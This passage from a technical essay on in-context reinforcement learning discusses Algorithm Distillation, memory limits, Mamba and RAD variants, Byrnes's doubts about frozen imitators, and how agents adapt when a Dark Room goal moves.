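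This is much stronger evidence of a learning procedure than a frozen agent's success on a new task. A new agent starts with no routes or motor skills, so it has to acquire them through the rule. The rule could still be specialised, for example to how far ahead rewards tend to lie in video games, and people chose the framework it operates in. DiscoRL also changes the agent's weights, so it is not in-context learning. An equivalent test for RL² would have to remove the network's knowledge of its tasks but keep its learning procedure, and nobody knows how to separate the two inside one set of weights.

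### Language models that receive rewards

Early tests of whether a language model can learn from rewards in its prompt were discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems and compared them with UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy choice. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and the researchers gave it a summary of each arm's results. In many other runs, a model stopped choosing the best arm early on and never returned to it, as a greedy learner can. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

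In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to estimate the value of each action in Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player has to reach a goal without falling into invisible holes. The model trained on records of ordinary reinforcement learning agents playing 250 maps, so it had other agents' behaviour to learn from. But the researchers shuffled the episodes, so the records did not show the agents improving and the model could not copy that improvement. Training mostly on failed episodes made little difference to the final result, which also counts against imitation.

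On 50 new maps of familiar sizes, the model reached the goal in about 10% of its early episodes, and its average reward then rose roughly tenfold. It also improved on larger maps, though less. However, all moves were random at the start, and the share chosen by the model rose gradually to 100% over the first 20 episodes. Part of the increase in reward would therefore have occurred even if the model had learned nothing from its context. The random moves also provided much of the exploration. Without them, the model tended to repeat the same path and performed poorly.

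Erasing the context before every episode would show how much of the rise came from learning. For now, another experiment gives better evidence. The researchers changed the map after 30 episodes, when the model was already choosing every move, and its reward dropped and then recovered almost fully. If they did not bring back the random moves, the model must have recovered by using its recent experience. It could have done so just by finding the new goal and returning to it.

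For models without such training, the most recent evidence points towards copying. Kwon and colleagues, who ran the false-score experiments described earlier, also tested whether a model benefits from building on its own attempts. They compared a record the model had accumulated over many rounds of scored attempts with attempts it had made without seeing any earlier ones. If each round had taught the model something, the accumulated record should have helped more. On programming problems, the two did about equally well, and in a text game about science experiments, the accumulated record led to a lower score.

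The model also tended to repeat failed attempts when they were in its prompt. Without a record of earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten sampled attempts. This rose to 30.5% when the prompt included those attempts and their true scores. Labelling every attempt a complete failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, although a learner that had just received ten zeros should try something else. An instruction to try something different left the rate at about 30%. Replacing the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced it to about 12%, below the rate without a record.

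A bandit with meaningless arm names would be a harder test than programming problems, because pretraining contains no information about which arm gives the most reward. Researchers could compare the model's choices with those of UCB and the greedy method, and with its own choices when the prompt leaves out the rewards.

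## Longer runs, limited memory and goals that move

Researchers can try to tell whether an agent is using a learning procedure or replaying a demonstrated improvement curve by running it for longer than any history in its training data, shrinking its memory, or changing the task partway through a run. Replaying a curve takes only enough memory to track the agent's position on it, and the agent has nothing left to copy when the curve ends. A learning procedure needs enough memory to hold its evidence, and it should keep improving as long as there is something left to learn.

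| Change | Replayed improvement curve | Learning procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer run | Levels off where the training histories ended, or becomes erratic | Keeps improving until it reaches the best possible return |
| Smaller memory | Loses its place on the curve | Loses the evidence that no longer fits |
| New goal partway | Keeps acting like an expert at the old goal, or starts the curve again | Gives up the old goal after enough unrewarded visits |

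A longer run is informative only if the training histories ended well below the best possible return, because otherwise both kinds of agent level off at the same return.

### How much memory AD needs

Laskin and colleagues trained several versions of AD with contexts of different lengths. The first signs of improvement appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal results required a context of two to four episodes. Their explanation is that a one-episode context still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins.

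This experiment was run in Dark Room according to the paper's text, but in Dark Key-to-Door according to the graph's caption. Two to four episodes would be 40 to 80 steps in Dark Room and 100 to 200 in Dark Key-to-Door. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, put the figure at 200 steps, which fits Dark Key-to-Door.

The ablation is good evidence that AD uses earlier episodes, but it doesn't show what AD uses them for. The lookup rule needs a record of where the last reward was, and a copier needs enough recent behaviour to identify its stage. Shortening the context also changed the training, because a network whose context is shorter than one episode is never trained on a sequence that shows improvement. Training one network with a long context and cutting its memory only at test time would be cleaner. That network would already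 have trained on short contexts, since the first actions in every training stretch have little before them.

Early critics of AD objected that a context of a few episodes is enough only for very simple tasks. If moves have random effects, an agent needs many observations to estimate the odds, but old observations keep dropping out of its context. Estimating a 10% chance to within about two percentage points takes over 200 tries of the same move, more than a 200-step context can hold.

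Kirsch and colleagues found a similar limit in their image experiments. They measured accessible memory, everything a network can carry forward from earlier inputs to its next prediction. This is the internal state in a recurrent network, while in a transformer it grows with the number of layers, the size of the keys and the length of the sequence. A transformer with four layers, keys of 64 numbers and a sequence of 100 examples has a memory on the order of 4 × 64 × 100 = 25,600 numbers, whereas a recurrent network with 256 units carries 256.

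Memory size was a better predictor than parameter count of how well an architecture learned new tasks. Architectures with equal memory did about equally well, even though their parameter counts differed markedly. Kirsch and colleagues reason that the memory has to hold everything the network has learned from the examples, as the weights do in gradient descent. This probably explains much of the LSTM's poor performance on scrambled digits. It also means that Dark Room, where an agent needs to remember only two coordinates, cannot be used to measure how much a network can learn in context.

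### Longer contexts with Mamba

The cost of attention grows with the square of the context length, which makes long contexts expensive. Beaussant and Mounsif replaced AD's transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose cost grows only in proportion to the length. In simplified form, it updates a state h at every step k:

hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B xₖ

yₖ = C hₖ

Here x is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are learned during training. The researchers kept one episode in every four to ten from each learning history and tried contexts ranging from a few episodes to the whole thinned history. The table gives their results with Mamba on four simulated robot tasks.

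| Task | Steps per episode | Training tasks | Effect of context length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a hidden target | 50 | 70 | A shorter context learned more efficiently |
| Push an object to a hidden place | 100 | 35 | Short contexts did well almost at once, and the whole history did better still |
| Run at a hidden speed | 200 | 15 | Only the whole history learned effectively |
| Run in a hidden direction | 200 | 30 | The longest contexts did best |

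Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, though only slightly on the reaching and speed tasks. AD with Mamba also beat MQL, a method that interacts with its training tasks, on two of the four. It beat MACAW, which learns from recorded data as AD does, on all four, but MACAW had far fewer training tasks than in its original experiments. AD came close to the source algorithm's final return on the reaching task and fell short on the other three. More memory helped AD approach the source algorithm's performance, but these results don't suggest that AD would surpass it.

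When the context holds the whole history and every training sequence starts at the source's first episode, a network can count the steps so far and act as skilfully as the source did at that point. This could explain the result on the speed task, where only the whole history worked. Researchers could check by filling the start of the context with twenty episodes of random behaviour. An agent that counts steps should then act like a source with twenty episodes of training, while an agent that learns from its context should act on whatever evidence the random episodes contain.

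### Compressing the past

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, keep the transformer but give it a summary of older experience. Their method, RAD, stores recent steps in full. When that store fills up, a second transformer compresses it, together with the previous summary z, into a candidate summary c. A gate then merges the two:

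z ← (1 − g) z + g (c + δ)

The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the old summary to replace, and δ is a learned correction.

One experiment tested whether the summary lasts by using a slot-machine problem with an interruption in the middle. The agent pulls arms 50 times, goes through a stretch of random actions with zero reward, and then pulls the same arms another 50 times. All the networks trained on UCB histories with a 50-step interruption. A version of AD that could remember only 50 steps had to explore the arms again after the interruption, while RAD and a version of AD with a 300-step memory did not. At interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, RAD still matched UCB, but the long-memory AD became much worse.

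That failure probably occurred because AD uses a learned code for each position in its context. Its training sequences were 150 steps long, so the codes for later positions were never trained. Forgetting is a less likely cause, because even the longest run, at 300 steps, fitted in AD's memory. RAD avoids the problem because its context never gets that long. Its success is good evidence that the summary survives a delay four times longer than in training. However, the test is easy in another respect, because the input marks the interrupting steps and the agent has to preserve only a count and an average reward for each arm.

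In Dark Room, Ma and colleagues also ran RAD past the end of its training histories, which lasted 50 episodes. They compared several ways of compressing the past, all of which improved with experience. The advantage of the one they chose became clearer after episode 50. A copy that kept acting like an expert would also have passed this test, because there is nothing more to learn in Dark Room once the agent can walk straight to the goal. The evidence of a practical gain is clearer, since RAD got more reward than AD in both grid environments while using 19% of AD's computation per action in Dark Room and 42% in Key-to-Door.

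### Can a frozen network reproduce a long learning run?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that longer memory will be enough. A deep Q-network adjusts its own weights as it plays. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of a Q-network that is learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play ten million more moves. Byrnes predicts that it will not keep improving to the point where it plays far better than anything it saw in training, as a real learning algorithm can. To do that, it would have to use its activations to achieve what the Q-network achieves by changing its weights millions of times.

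Byrnes supports this by comparing two imitators. The first is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable program and would need impossible amounts of computation. Those programs include the Q-learning program, so with enough data the method converges on it and would go on learning just as the Q-network does. The second is a transformer, which can represent only the functions that some setting of its weights can compute in a forward pass. With enough data, it converges on the function closest to the Q-network's behaviour, but Byrnes expects even that function to fall far short. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

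Byrnes accepts that a forward pass can imitate a small number of weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues' construction does, but disputes that it can imitate long runs in which each step builds on earlier ones. The argument is convincing against exact reproduction, but an imitator could use a different procedure that improves performance as much. In Dark Room, for example, remembering two coordinates replaces thousands of A3C's updates. The argument is stronger for a skill like playing Breakout, which is unlikely to be captured by two numbers.

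Some replies blame the transformer rather than imitation. Each input passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network's depth limits how many successive gradient steps a forward pass can carry out, however long the context. A recurrent network has no such limit, because it carries its state forward. Byrnes agrees that a state of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for a billion weights, but doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would be practical to run. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate UCB for 50 steps and reported that it kept learning until step 100, but UCB needs very little memory. Liang and Lai's frozen network applied a learning rule 3,000 times in a row by taking its own output as its next input, but they had trained it on the rule itself.

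Others reply that a language model can write notes, which carry the results of its last layer back to its first. Byrnes answers that every forward pass has to make sense of the notes from scratch. Byrnes's example is a model whose training text contains no linear algebra but whose context contains several textbooks on it. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, the model must first work out what a matrix is and how to multiply two of them. Byrnes thinks one forward pass has too few layers for this, whatever the notes contain. A defender of notes replies that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers absorb quickly. The stored keys and values for those explanations would then work much like updated weights. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the textbook experiment.

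One reader offered a published agent as a counterexample. It was trained on PPO's learning histories, and in one graph its return rose above PPO's. The reader withdrew this evidence after Byrnes pointed out that PPO had probably trained for much longer than the graph showed, so the agent's training data may have included far better play.

Byrnes proposes the early-cutoff test suggested above for the demonstrator ceiling, with the imitator running far beyond the partial histories it trained on. The task should require skills that build on one another. Byrnes would be wrong if the frozen imitator kept finding better strategies that were absent from its data and kept pace with a source that went on training. If it levelled off near the cutoff while the source kept improving, that would count against the defenders, though they could still blame the architecture. The researchers should therefore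 repeat the test with recurrent networks of increasing memory. A plateau that rose with memory would support that defence, and one that stayed in the same place would be strong evidence against it.

### Why an agent may keep an outdated goal

Each of AD's training histories comes from a single task that never changes. In Dark Room, the square where the source algorithm finds a reward remains the goal for the rest of the history. Trusting an old reward is therefore always right, and the histories contain no examples of an agent giving up a goal that no longer gives a reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of changing tasks, lists this as one possible reason for a frozen network to fail after the task changes.

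Ma and colleagues' analysis of AD makes the problem more precise. They show that a perfectly trained network chooses its actions by

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where x is the history so far, M runs over the training tasks, and the last term is the probability that the source would take action a in task M after that history. This is task identification with a learning source in place of stored routes. Every M has one fixed goal. If the history contains a reward on one square and later an unrewarded visit to the same square, no M could have produced it, and P(M | x) has no defined value. Training therefore leaves open what the network should do.

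Tests on held-out tasks do not expose the problem, because the agent normally starts each task with an empty memory. Clearing the memory when the task changes would also hide it. Run and Ding argue that the central case is when old and new evidence are in the same context and the agent has to work out which still applies. The change should also be unannounced, or the agent may only need to read the announcement. Rentschler and Roberts ran this kind of test by changing the map after 30 episodes, and their language model recovered.

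### A goal that moves after episode 50

This example uses the earlier numbering of Dark Room, with the agent starting at (5, 5). For the first 50 episodes, the goal is at (8, 3), five moves away. Once the agent has found it, it collects a reward on each step from 5 to 20, for a return of 16. From episode 51, the goal is at (2, 7), also five moves away. If the agent remembers the last 80 steps, or four episodes, and got a return of 16 in each, its memory at the start of episode 51 contains 64 rewards from a square that no longer gives any.

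| Agent | Episodes 51 and 52 | Episodes 53 and 54 | From episode 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup rule | Stands on the old goal | Stands on the old goal | Wanders at random until it finds the new goal |
| Identifier that assumes a fixed goal but allows for false rewards | Stands on the old goal | Searches other squares | Goes to the new goal once it has found it |
| Copier that judges its stage by how skilful its recent moves look | Walks to the old goal like an expert | The same | The same, since its own moves keep refilling its memory |
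| Learner that expects goals to move | Leaves the old goal and searches | Searches, or goes to the new goal | Has found the new goal by the end of episode 55 if it searches systematically |

The lookup rule leaves the old goal only when the last reward from it drops out of memory, at the end of episode 54. If the rule then has a 10% chance of finding the new goal in each episode, it succeeds around episode 64 on average. The identifier weighs rewarded and unrewarded steps equally. After two failed episodes, its memory holds 32 rewarded and 32 unrewarded steps at the old goal, so that square is no more likely to be the goal than one it has not visited.

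More memory makes both of these agents slower to adapt. A lookup rule that remembers 50 episodes would stand on the empty square until the end of episode 100. An identifier whose memory holds 40 episodes, all of them successful, would need 20 failures before the old goal lost its advantage, since each failure also pushes an old success out of memory. Keeping old evidence helps an agent on the interrupted slot machine but hurts it in this run, so methods that extend AD's memory need both tests. Run and Ding recommend a similar pair, one where the agent should discard old context and one where it should recover it. Moving the goal back to (8, 3) later in the run would test recovery.

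Run and Ding measure how quickly an agent adapts by its recovery time, the number of episodes after a change until its average return over a short window reaches a set fraction of the best possible return. With a window of three episodes and a fraction of 90%, the agent needs an average return of at least 14.4. A lookup agent that first finds the new goal by chance late in episode 64 would have a recovery time of 14 episodes. It would help to run the same network with an empty memory from episode 51. If it finds the goal sooner with an empty memory, the old evidence is slowing adaptation.

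Slow recovery would not prove that AD had merely copied a curve. The source algorithm changes its policy gradually and may hardly explore by episode 50, so a faithful copy of its learning procedure would also keep returning to the old square. Researchers would have to move the goal for the source algorithm too and compare the two recovery times. They could also train AD on histories in which the goal moves, which would probably teach it to leave a square that no longer holds the goal. But if the goal always moved after episode 50 in training, the network could learn the schedule, so the test would have to move the goal at other times.
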